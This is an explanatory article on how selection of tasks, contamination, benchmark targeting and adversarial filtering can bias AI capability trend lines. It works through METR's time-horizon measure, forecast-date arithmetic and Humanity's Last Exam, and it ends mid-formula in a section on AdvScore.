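# Selection effects, contamination and benchmark targeting as biases in AI trend data

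## How does a benchmark score become a forecast date, and where can bias enter?

Trend extrapolation is a method of forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster draws a line through past measurements of AI systems and extends it to find the date when it reaches a chosen level, such as the ability to do a month of a programmer's work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one of the field's main methods, alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models built on trends in computing power.

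Most of the measurements come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. If the tasks make AI look more capable than it is, or a model saw the answers in training, or a laboratory tuned its model to a prominent test, the scores will be wrong, and the forecast date may be too. An error that affects every score equally distorts a forecast only to a limited extent, but an error that grows from year to year distorts it more the further ahead one forecasts.

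### From scores to a trend line

The forecaster starts with a list of models, release dates and scores, usually keeps only the frontier scores (the best score any system had reached by each date), and fits a trend line to those points.

Many benchmarks saturate too quickly to provide a long trend line. A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. In a table of results from the research institute Epoch AI, Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 54% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, in February 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% the following month, which left almost no room for later models to show an improvement. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, the same GPT-4 scored 1%, but GPT-5 reached 91% in August 2025. Epoch puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years.

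A forecaster also can't simply extrapolate a percentage score. Suppose the frontier score on a benchmark goes from 20% to 50% to 80% in successive years. A straight line would reach 110% a year later, which is impossible. A curve that stays under 100% avoids this, but its flattening can be mistaken for a slowdown in ability. On the S-shaped "logistic" curve that test theorists often use to link ability to score, equal steps of ability take the score from 50% to 73%, then 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3 even though ability rises at a steady pace. The date at which the score nears 100% is only the date at which the test can no longer measure much improvement, because a system that answers everything correctly and one twice as capable would get the same score.

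Forecasters therefore look for a scale without a ceiling. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that anyone has found a proper one. A claim such as "AI is improving exponentially" needs a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of "better", just as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of "hotter". Lewis argues that every existing measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it. This objection also applies to the two measures below, which people still use.

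### The time horizon

The better known of the two comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

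To compute it, METR first needs a length for every task. The original suite held 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds (picking out which of four files is a shell script), a mid-length one takes 56 minutes (writing a program to convert data from one format to another), and the longest take a day's work or more. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so if two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no usable human time, a researcher estimates one. Most long tasks have estimated lengths. After METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more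 had measured human times (METR, 2026).

The people METR timed were new to each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, but someone who knows the project would be quicker. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers.

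The AI system then attempts the same tasks, typically about eight times each, inside a scaffold: software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure and fits a logistic curve to success against task length. With *t* for the human length of a task and *p* for the model's chance of success, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

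METR chooses *h* and *β* separately for each model, taking the values that make its observed successes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For a model with *h* of two hours and *β* of 1, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than horizons at 50%, which corresponds to a *β* between roughly 0.8 and 1.

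The 50% horizon measures task length by how long a human takes, though people misread it as the time an AI system can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human. The 50% describes success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on each task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on the kind of work tested. In notes on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its visual display.

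METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon of the best models doubles at a fixed interval, called the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons doubled faster among later models. METR's January 2026 estimates are 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

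The time horizon has no maximum in principle, but the task suite limits how long a horizon METR can measure. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and its results page warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

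Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), the other widely used measure, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single ability score per model. It uses a form of item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together, so that models with results on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale.

### The date formula

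Suppose the horizon today (date t₀) is h₀ and it doubles every *d* months. After a further *m* months it stands at h₀ × 2^(m/d). Setting this equal to a target horizon *H* and solving for the date *T* gives

T = t₀ + d × log₂(H/h₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come, and *d* is the time each one takes. Take an invented case: a present horizon of 8 hours, a doubling time of 4 months, and a target of 128 hours. The target is 16 times the present horizon, which is four doublings, so the forecast is 16 months. (For an index measured in points, such as the ECI, the forecaster divides the remaining points by the points gained per month.)

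Choosing the target requires a judgement about what matters. Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, a month of working time, partly because new employees take about that long to settle in and start producing value. Their long-run trend reaches that target around mid-2029, and the faster 2024–2025 trend reaches it sooner.

The formula assumes that *d* stays constant and that every doubling is an equal step. But *d* can change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a METR investigation of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which estimated that the company's scores on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty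 hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The forecasts extend beyond the longest tasks, and no one knows whether difficulty has similar flat or steep stretches there.

### Level errors and slope errors

Now suppose that every measured horizon is too long by the same factor *k*. On the logarithmic scale this adds the same amount to every point. The whole line sits too high but keeps its slope, so the forecaster still gets *d* right. This is a level error. The true present horizon is h₀/k, there are log₂(k) more doublings to wait for, and the true date is later by

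d × log₂(k)

In the invented case, if the true horizon is 4 hours and not 8, *k* is 2, one more doubling remains, and the wait is 20 months instead of 16. The target does not appear in this correction, so the delay is the same four months whether the target is a week of work or a year of it. Even a tenfold overstatement adds only about 13 months. (If the forecaster only wants to know when METR's chart will show 128 hours, a level error does no harm at all. It matters when the target stands for something outside the test.)

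A slope error is a bias that grows or shrinks over time and so changes the measured rate of progress. Let the overstatement itself double every *g* months. The measured horizon then rises through real progress and through growing bias together, and the two rates add:

1/d(measured) = 1/d(true) + 1/g

If the true doubling time is 6 months and a bias doubles once a year, the measured doubling time is 4 months, since 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4. Even if today's figure of 8 hours is right, the four doublings take 24 months at the true rate, compared with 16 at the measured rate. The forecast error is the difference in doubling times multiplied by the number of doublings, so it grows with the distance to the target. The table extends this invented example to 2,048 hours, about a working year.

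| Target | Forecast as measured | True horizon half as long | True doubling time 6 months | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 hours | 16 months | 20 months | 24 months | 30 months |
| 2,048 hours | 32 months | 36 months | 48 months | 54 months |

With both errors present the delay is a little more than the sum of the two, because the extra doubling also takes six months.

Bias can also make progress look slower or the forecast too late. A test that understates AI ability by a constant factor delays the forecast date, and an upward bias that shrinks over the years makes the trend look flatter than it is. A bias can steepen the trend line without growing steadily. If it inflates only the results of models from the last two years, by a constant factor, it raises the recent end of the line and leaves the older end where it was.

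METR's data offer some evidence that errors in the level of the horizons are more common than errors in the slope of the trend. Error bars on a single horizon have extended about a factor of two in each direction. But a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon, so much of this error is shared across models, and Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any one horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

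The reanalysis is only partly reassuring, because it varied the human times but not the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new mix of tasks. METR considers the new suite an improvement, so the change may have removed a slope error rather than introduced one. A clearer case of slope error came in March, when METR (2026) explained a mistake in its curve fitting. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. ErnestScribbler also names a possible slope error that can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the human times for those tasks are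 too short relative to the rest.

### Where bias enters

Bias can enter at any step from the choice of tasks to the drawing of the line:

- Designers favour verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly against known criteria, and AI may do better on these than on other work.
- Some designers use adversarial filtering, keeping only those questions that one or more current models get wrong.
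- Test questions, answers or close equivalents get into a model's training data (contamination).
- Laboratories choose training data, model variants or reported results so as to score well on particular benchmarks (benchmark targeting).
- Forecasters read the trend from the highest of many noisy scores, which pushes it upwards (record-value bias).
- Evaluators change their elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that get the best out of a model, or allow more test-time compute, the computation a model spends while answering.
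- Builders of a combined index decide which benchmarks go into it and how to link them.

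## Which tasks get turned into benchmarks, and does that choice flatter AI?

Benchmark makers cannot draw a random sample of human work. Nobody has a list of all such work, and most of what would be on it makes a poor test. Suppose a manager asks a programmer to make a shop's checkout page less confusing. The programmer knows the product, asks a colleague what customers complain about and tries two versions, and the manager picks the better one. A benchmark maker who wants to use this job has to change it:

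- The maker writes out everything the model needs to know, because the model has no colleague to ask.
- A rule that a program can apply, such as a set of tests the page must pass, replaces the manager's opinion.
- The job moves into a sealed software environment that starts afresh for every attempt, because many models will each try it several times. Customers, colleagues and outside events drop out.
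- If every current model already succeeds, or if success looks many years away, the maker usually discards the task, since it would not separate one model from another.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the tasks that remain as "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified". Lee contrasts them with workplaces where it isn't clear what needs doing and people may disagree about the quality of the result. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also sees a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks and attributes it to the need for mechanical marking.

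METR openly acknowledges that its tasks differ from real ones. According to its original paper, as quoted in Transformer, a program can score all of the tasks, none involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. In its January 2026 note on the limits of the time horizon, METR describes a trade-off between realism, diversity, the cost of building a task and the cost of running it.

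The properties that make a task easy to test also make it easy to train on. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. The method needs a large supply of automatically marked problems. Newsroom America reports that it has produced gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success can't be defined precisely or results take a long time to show, as when choosing a new line of research. METR concludes that to build an automatically marked test that doesn't overestimate real-world performance at all, it would essentially have to build more realistic training problems than the laboratories do.

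*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports large gains in 2025 in fields with easily verified answers. Leading systems went from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, and from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. These improvements came largely without bigger training runs. These figures don't cover work that is hard to verify, so they can't show how much of the progress is limited to questions with easily checked answers.

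### The argument about benchmarkable problems

*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more fully that this selection flatters AI. The essayist calls a problem "benchmarkable" if someone can write a precise, automatic test for its solution. Many important problems aren't benchmarkable, because people call something a problem precisely when they don't yet know how to solve it. A benchmarkable problem has at least a known criterion for success, and often a known way to measure partial progress.

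The essayist infers that benchmarkable problems tend to be easier than others, because if people can already state exactly what a solution must look like, the solution is probably not far from what they know. The essayist acknowledges exceptions, including some famous open problems in mathematics. Developers can also train a model against a known criterion until the model does well. Benchmarks therefore favour the skills that current AI systems are most likely to have, and their scores may overestimate AI ability in general.

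The two parts of this argument affect the time horizon differently. If checkable problems are simply easier, people also finish them faster, so METR records a shorter task length and the horizon need not change. The horizon is too long only if checkability helps AI more than it helps people. Training gives a good reason to expect that, since the professionals METR timed had not practised on thousands of automatically marked variants of each job. The claim about training therefore matters more here, and it is also better supported. The claim about easiness still matters to a forecaster who wants to know when AI will invent something new, because a short human time on a routine task is weak evidence about that.

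Readers on the forum replied that the METR trend is an observed pattern. One compared it to scaling laws, the observed relationships between the size of a training run and a model's prediction error. Nobody has a theory that fully explains why lower prediction error brings so many useful abilities, yet the pattern has held. On this view, the essayist's doubts about what the horizon means are no reason to expect the trend to change.

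Another commenter thought METR's robustness checks did little to answer the essay. An experiment on fixes to METR's own code was closer to real work, but the fixes were still verifiable software engineering. The commenter took METR's later work on other fields as modest evidence that horizons double within months in many domains, but as almost no evidence of how well AI can now invent new science or take over the world, the abilities the commenter cared about.

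A METR researcher also objected in the comments that the essayist had misdescribed the paper's checks as mostly about whether brute force could solve a task. The essayist partly agreed and promised an edit, but still thought the checks were narrow because solving real problems often takes novel thoughts.

### Messy tasks

In METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues ran the check most relevant to this dispute. They listed 16 properties that tend to make real work harder than test tasks, such as a novel situation, a finite resource or a need for real-time coordination. They then gave each of the longer tasks a messiness score, which was the number of these properties it had.

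Models did worse on messy tasks than task length alone would predict. Each extra messiness point was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. This can be roughly converted into an error in the level of the time horizon. Near 50% success, on a logistic curve with *β* between 0.8 and 1, making a task about 40% to 50% longer lowers the success rate by the same amount. If the effect compounds, a model's horizon would be five to seven times shorter on jobs with five more messiness points than the typical test task.

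However, success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and less messy tasks. This supports the view that messiness lowers the trend line without flattening it. It is the best direct evidence available, but it covers a narrow range of messiness. The average task scored about 3 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The comparison also ends with the models of early 2025.

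Even within software, human effort does not always predict how hard a task is for AI. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price should roughly track the hours it takes, but it did not correlate with the models' success. METR mentions this result and says it has no explanation.

### Other kinds of work

Differences between fields can be much larger than the effect of messiness within software. METR found fairly similar horizons for mathematics and software. Horizons for visual computer use are far shorter, partly because models are poor at perceiving what is on the screen. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

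The factor of 40 to 100 for visual computer use is five to seven doublings, so a forecaster who applies a software horizon to office work done through a screen would be several doublings too optimistic. The gap could change, because the comparison depends on the models of the time, and a specific weakness such as poor perception might disappear faster than the general trend suggests.

The evidence on the pace of improvement is weaker. One commenter on the LessWrong essay summarised METR's follow-up work as showing roughly exponential growth in several fields, but at different rates. If so, the choice of field affects the slope of the trend as well as its level. A software benchmark may be suitable for forecasting automated programming, but forecasting the automation of most jobs requires a mixture of tasks, and the estimated doubling time will depend on how much weight each field receives.

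Success rates also vary by task within a single company. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

### Choosing tasks that models are about to master

METR writes in the January 2026 note that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one to two years. It tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but accepts that selection bias is possible.

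Choosing tasks just beyond what models can do is a sensible way to build a test. Tasks that models could already do would produce scores near 100% on the first day, and tasks twenty years out of reach would produce zeros for a long time. But this choice has a strange effect on the resulting trend. Suppose there are 100 programming jobs that each take a skilled person eight hours. Models can do 50 of them today and learn to do ten more each year. A benchmark maker with perfect foresight leaves out those 50 and uses the 20 that models will learn to do over the next two years.

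| Time since launch | Share of all 100 jobs that models can do | Score on the 20-job benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% |
| One year | 60% | 50% |
| Two years | 70% | 100% |

The benchmark understates AI ability by 50 points at launch because its maker left out every task that models already did well. Two years later it overstates AI ability by 30 points because its maker also left out every task that would take longer. Over that period, the score rises five times as fast as the share of jobs that models can do.

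Real makers guess much less well than this, so the real effect must be weaker. But the example explains why a critic can fairly complain that new benchmarks concentrate on the weaknesses of AI while another critic fairly complains that they make progress look too fast. The low starting score is especially easy to misread. A result near zero on a brand-new test says little about how much of the surrounding work AI can do, since the maker looked for failures. (Some makers go further and reject individual questions that a named model answers correctly, which has side effects of its own.)

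METR's chart is less exposed to selection bias than a single benchmark because METR keeps its easy tasks. As Lee explains, it needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't to bracket the model's ability. The horizon also compares tasks of different lengths, so it matters whether the eight-hour tasks in the suite are typical of eight-hour work. If METR avoids eight-hour tasks that look hopeless for AI, the remaining ones will be unusually easy for AI given their length, and the horizon will come out too long. Avoiding tasks that models can already do would make it too short. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

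Choosing tasks that models were expected to master soon could also have made the trend line too steep, because METR can't have chosen its shortest tasks this way. The original suite included 66 single-step tasks that take a person a few seconds, such as completing one word of code, and the models of 2025 could already do these. The selection could therefore have affected only the longer tasks, which determine the horizons of recent models. An upward bias in those horizons would raise the recent end of the line and steepen it. If the selection had inflated horizons by the same factor at every task length, the whole line would be too high but its slope would be unchanged.

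METR also selects which human attempts to count, and this makes AI look worse. It averages only successful attempts, so a person who gives up after six hours doesn't affect the task's recorded length, even though the attempt shows that the task can take longer than that. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28–47%. METR had left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. However, METR expects that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would have been faster than the people it timed, which would shorten the horizons.

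### Does the flattery grow over time?

METR trusts its slope more than its levels partly because its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the selection of tasks flatters AI four times as much at the long end as at the short end, two of those 13 doublings are false, and the true doubling time is about 18% longer than the measured one. That error would be tolerable in a forecast that uses the whole history since 2019.

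The same mistake has a larger effect on a trend drawn through recent models. In Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a little over four doublings in 14 months, or one every 3.4 months. If a fourfold bias entered during this period, only about two of the doublings were real and the true doubling time was about 6.5 months. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is too wide to reveal an error of this size. METR also reports a related concern from its researcher Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks could lead it to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

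There are two reasons to think that a bias from task selection has in fact grown. One is the timing of the new training methods. Laboratories began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning at about the time that horizons started doubling faster. If this mainly helped with checkable tasks, some of the speed-up is confined to those tasks. An extreme case gives a sense of scale. METR's doubling time was 207 days on the long-run trend and 89 days for models released since 2024. Suppose that ability at work which programs can't check had stayed on the slower trend. The ratio between the two horizons would then double every 156 days, and after two years it would be about 25. (This is rough, since the two doubling times come from different versions of METR's suite.)

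The messiness comparison cannot rule this out, because it stops just as the new methods were spreading and even its messy tasks were marked automatically. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in pace, but warned that the underlying index consists of easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR also thought its estimate could prove too low if automating more research tasks sped up progress again.

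The other reason is that self-contained tasks become less typical as they get longer. Many real five-minute jobs, such as looking up a fact or fixing a spreadsheet formula, need no help from anyone. But METR points out that most months-long work requires collaboration, while all its tasks are self-contained. None of the tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person, so METR cannot say whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's usual feedback. If AI is worse at the parts of real work that the tasks leave out, the overstatement grows with the horizon, which is a slope error.

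METR addressed some of this on 20 November 2026 in an update by Kinniment and colleagues, who warn in its title that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review, capabilities on checkable tasks kept rising exponentially even with the longer tasks included. This counts against the idea that the earlier trend depended on a few easy long tasks and would collapse once METR added others. It does not test the worry about checkability, because longer tasks can still be scored automatically. The times humans need for the tasks are again estimates, so Cunningham's worry also applies. Fithian recommends reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots of how well human time tracks difficulty for AI, particularly when a suite grows to include longer tasks.

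The more informative results in the update are about judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another test, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These tasks are much closer to what forecasters of automated AI research care about, because a researcher has to decide which experiment is worth running before any program can mark the result. The failures are good evidence that horizons on checkable tasks overstate ability at research as a whole, though two kinds of task are too few to show by how much.

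But the models' judgment also improved. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The bar may have been fairly low, since a design can be above it and still not be useful. Even so, the change suggests that some of the progress on checkable work carries over to judgment, which makes the extreme case above, in which training helps only with checkable work, harder to believe.

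OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, but people still disagree about how to interpret the difference and how much carries over. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into a doubling time, because nobody knows how far apart those grades are. Such ratings would fit either a growing gap or a constant one. Matt Putz of METR, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

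## What happens when questions are kept because current models fail them?

Benchmark makers who try to pick tasks that models can't do yet are guessing, and some of their guesses are wrong. In adversarial filtering, they instead test candidate questions on one or more current models, discard the questions that the models answer correctly and build the benchmark from the rest. Researchers call a model used in this way an adversary.

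The method is older than today's chatbots. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, cite examples going back to 2016. In 2018 researchers used it to build SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, and a year later they built a successor, HellaSwag, using stronger models as adversaries. For Adversarial NLI, a 2020 test of whether one statement follows from another, people wrote each question while a model tried to answer it, and saw at once whether they had fooled it.

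Filtering has a practical advantage because a test can be much smaller when it contains few questions that every model gets right. According to Bowman and Dahl, a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of a model's errors, takes about a hundred times as many.

### How the makers of Humanity's Last Exam filtered it

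Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a prominent recent example. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for hard questions, and nearly 1,000 specialists contributed. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that every question first went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without an image also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model tested on it answered wrongly. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed.

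Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through to human reviewers. The public exam had 3,000 questions at launch in January 2025 and has 2,500 after several rounds of error-checking.

### Failing by bad luck

Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so some questions pass a filter only because the model happened to get them wrong on that run. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 easier questions and a 30% chance of solving each of 50 harder ones, so its expected score on the whole set is 60%. If the benchmark's maker runs the model once and keeps only the questions it fails, about 5 of the easier questions and 35 of the harder ones will remain.

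The filtering run scores 0% on these 40 questions because the maker kept only questions the model failed. If the maker runs the same model again, it should solve 4.5 of the 5 easier questions and 10.5 of the 35 harder ones, which is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%. If the maker publishes the 0% score and another developer then releases a model of equal ability, the new model will seem much better than the old one.

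Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A second filtering run would discard most of the easier questions that the model had missed by bad luck, and the model would then score about 31% on what remained. Further runs could not bring the expected score below 30%, because the model has a 0.3 chance of answering each of the harder questions correctly.

HLE's published scores largely avoid this problem, because the organisers reran the filtering models on the finished exam. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers, and chose to keep the questions the models got right rather than filter more aggressively. The rebound was far smaller than in the invented example, which suggests that the models had almost no chance of answering most of the surviving questions correctly.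 Luck in the filtering run can therefore explain only a few percentage points of any later rise.

### From 3% to 25%

A year after launch, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published newer scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 21.6% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, 25.3%. The error margin on GPT-5's score is 1.7 points, so the rise from o1's 8.0% is much too large to be noise. (The starting point depends a little on the version of the exam. The Decoder reported 9.1% for o1 on the original 3,000 questions.)

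The low starting scores are harder to interpret. About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so a system that guessed at random on those and got everything else wrong could score up to 4.8% on average. GPT-4o scored less than that. The difference between scores of 3% and 5% may reflect little more than lucky guesses, and Phan and colleagues warn against treating small rises near zero as progress.

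The low scores also did not mean that the models of late 2024 knew almost nothing at expert level. The 70,000 attempts yielded only about 13,000 questions, so in most attempts at least one adversary probably found the answer. This ratio is rough, since some attempts may have been new versions of the same question, but it comes closer to measuring the models' performance on expert questions in general than a score on questions they had already failed.

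A low initial score is also a poor predictor of how long a benchmark will last. Scale AI's launch announcement quoted the creator of MATH, a set of competition problems, as saying that the best model scored under 10% in 2021 and that scores were above 90% three years later.

### Stronger adversaries and their relatives

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report the most systematic experiment on filtering in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took four existing, unfiltered language tests and filtered each one using 18 different models in turn as the adversary. They then scored all 18 models on every filtered version.

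The adversary turned each question into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers, each trained on a different random part of the data, then tried to predict the answer from those numbers. The researchers removed the questions that most classifiers got right and repeated the process until each round removed few questions. The questions that remained had been consistently hard for the adversary, so luck played less of a role than it would have in a single trial.

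Stronger adversaries produced lower scores for nearly all models. On MNLI, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The differences between models also shrank. On MNLI and a similar test, SNLI, all models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could change their ranking. The effect was weaker on two tests of common sense that the models had not mastered as well.

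This compression can distort a trend line. If a benchmark maker filters questions with the best model of the day, earlier models will cluster near the bottom even if they differed a lot in ability. Later models will rise from there. A chart of all the models will show a flat stretch and then a sudden climb, with the bend close to the filtering date. HLE's scores have roughly this shape, though they can't show how much of the bend is real.

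Phang and colleagues also found that filtering most hurt models related to the adversary. Models built from the same pretrained base as the adversary usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. On the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, the model that had served as adversary scored well below chance. Unlike the effect of bad luck, this one remains when the adversary is run again, because the questions concentrate on the adversary's lasting weaknesses.

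In the invented example, another model might have the same 60% ability as the adversary but unrelated strengths and weaknesses. The filter would not select for questions this model tends to get wrong, so the model would score about 60% on the 40 surviving questions, compared with 37.5% for the adversary on a second run. A forecaster would see a gain of more than 20 points even though the two models have equal ability.

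HLE's launch results show little sign of such a handicap. On text-only questions, DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the filtering, scored 8.5%, while o1, which was, scored 7.8%. The highest launch score, 13.4%, came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which is related to several of the models used in the filtering. Its lead over o1 was largest in mathematics, and it did worse than o1 in the humanities, which looks more like a difference in skills than a benefit of being left out of the filtering. Filtering with several models from different companies may have helped, because the selection didn't depend on the quirks of a single model. This comparison of scores is crude, because nobody knows how the models would have ranked on the unfiltered questions. Phang and colleagues' experiments also used much smaller models, trained specifically for each test, so the size of their effects may not carry over to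 HLE.

### Bad questions survive too

When a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the filter tends to keep the question. Suppose that 3 of every 100 candidate questions have a wrong answer key and that the adversary solves 80% of the other 97. The filter keeps all 3 bad questions and about 19 good ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 3% to 13%. Phang and colleagues found something similar in real data. With stronger adversaries, a larger share of the surviving questions were ones on which human annotators had disagreed about the answer. The researchers could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

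HLE's organisers tried to remove errors through expert review, a public reward scheme for reporting mistakes and two audits of 200 questions each. They still estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, and some questions draw on unpublished research that is hard for an outsider to check. But if a large part of that 15.4% is wrong, even a perfect system would score well below 100%. Progress would then seem to slow as scores approached that limit, whereas filtering makes early progress seem faster than it is.

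### What the filter leaves out

Bowman and Dahl's more basic objection is that a benchmark should test everything a task requires, including what current models already do well. Filtering can remove whole skills from the test because the adversary model has mastered them. The remaining questions may be hard, but they no longer represent the task, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model can do the rest.

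This also creates a bad incentive. A new model can beat the adversary by making fewer mistakes or just different ones, since the questions that would expose its new mistakes are no longer in the test. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could exploit this by avoiding the adversary's training data. In the invented example, the same effect gave a model with unrelated weaknesses more than 20 extra points, though it was no better.

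They accept the complaints about easy benchmarks that led people to filter questions, but would rather fix the benchmarks through better question design, more careful checking and larger or harder test sets. This is reasonable, but expensive when a new test may saturate within a couple of years. The narrower lesson for forecasters is that a score on a filtered test doesn't measure the share of a field that AI has mastered.

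### Measuring difficulty against people

Another approach is to ask whether the questions are hard for models compared with people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore for this. They collect answers from people and models and use item response theory to estimate, for each question, the chance that a skilled person answers correctly and the chance that a skilled model does. With *μ* for the human chance minus the model chance, the score is

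AdvScore = μ × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

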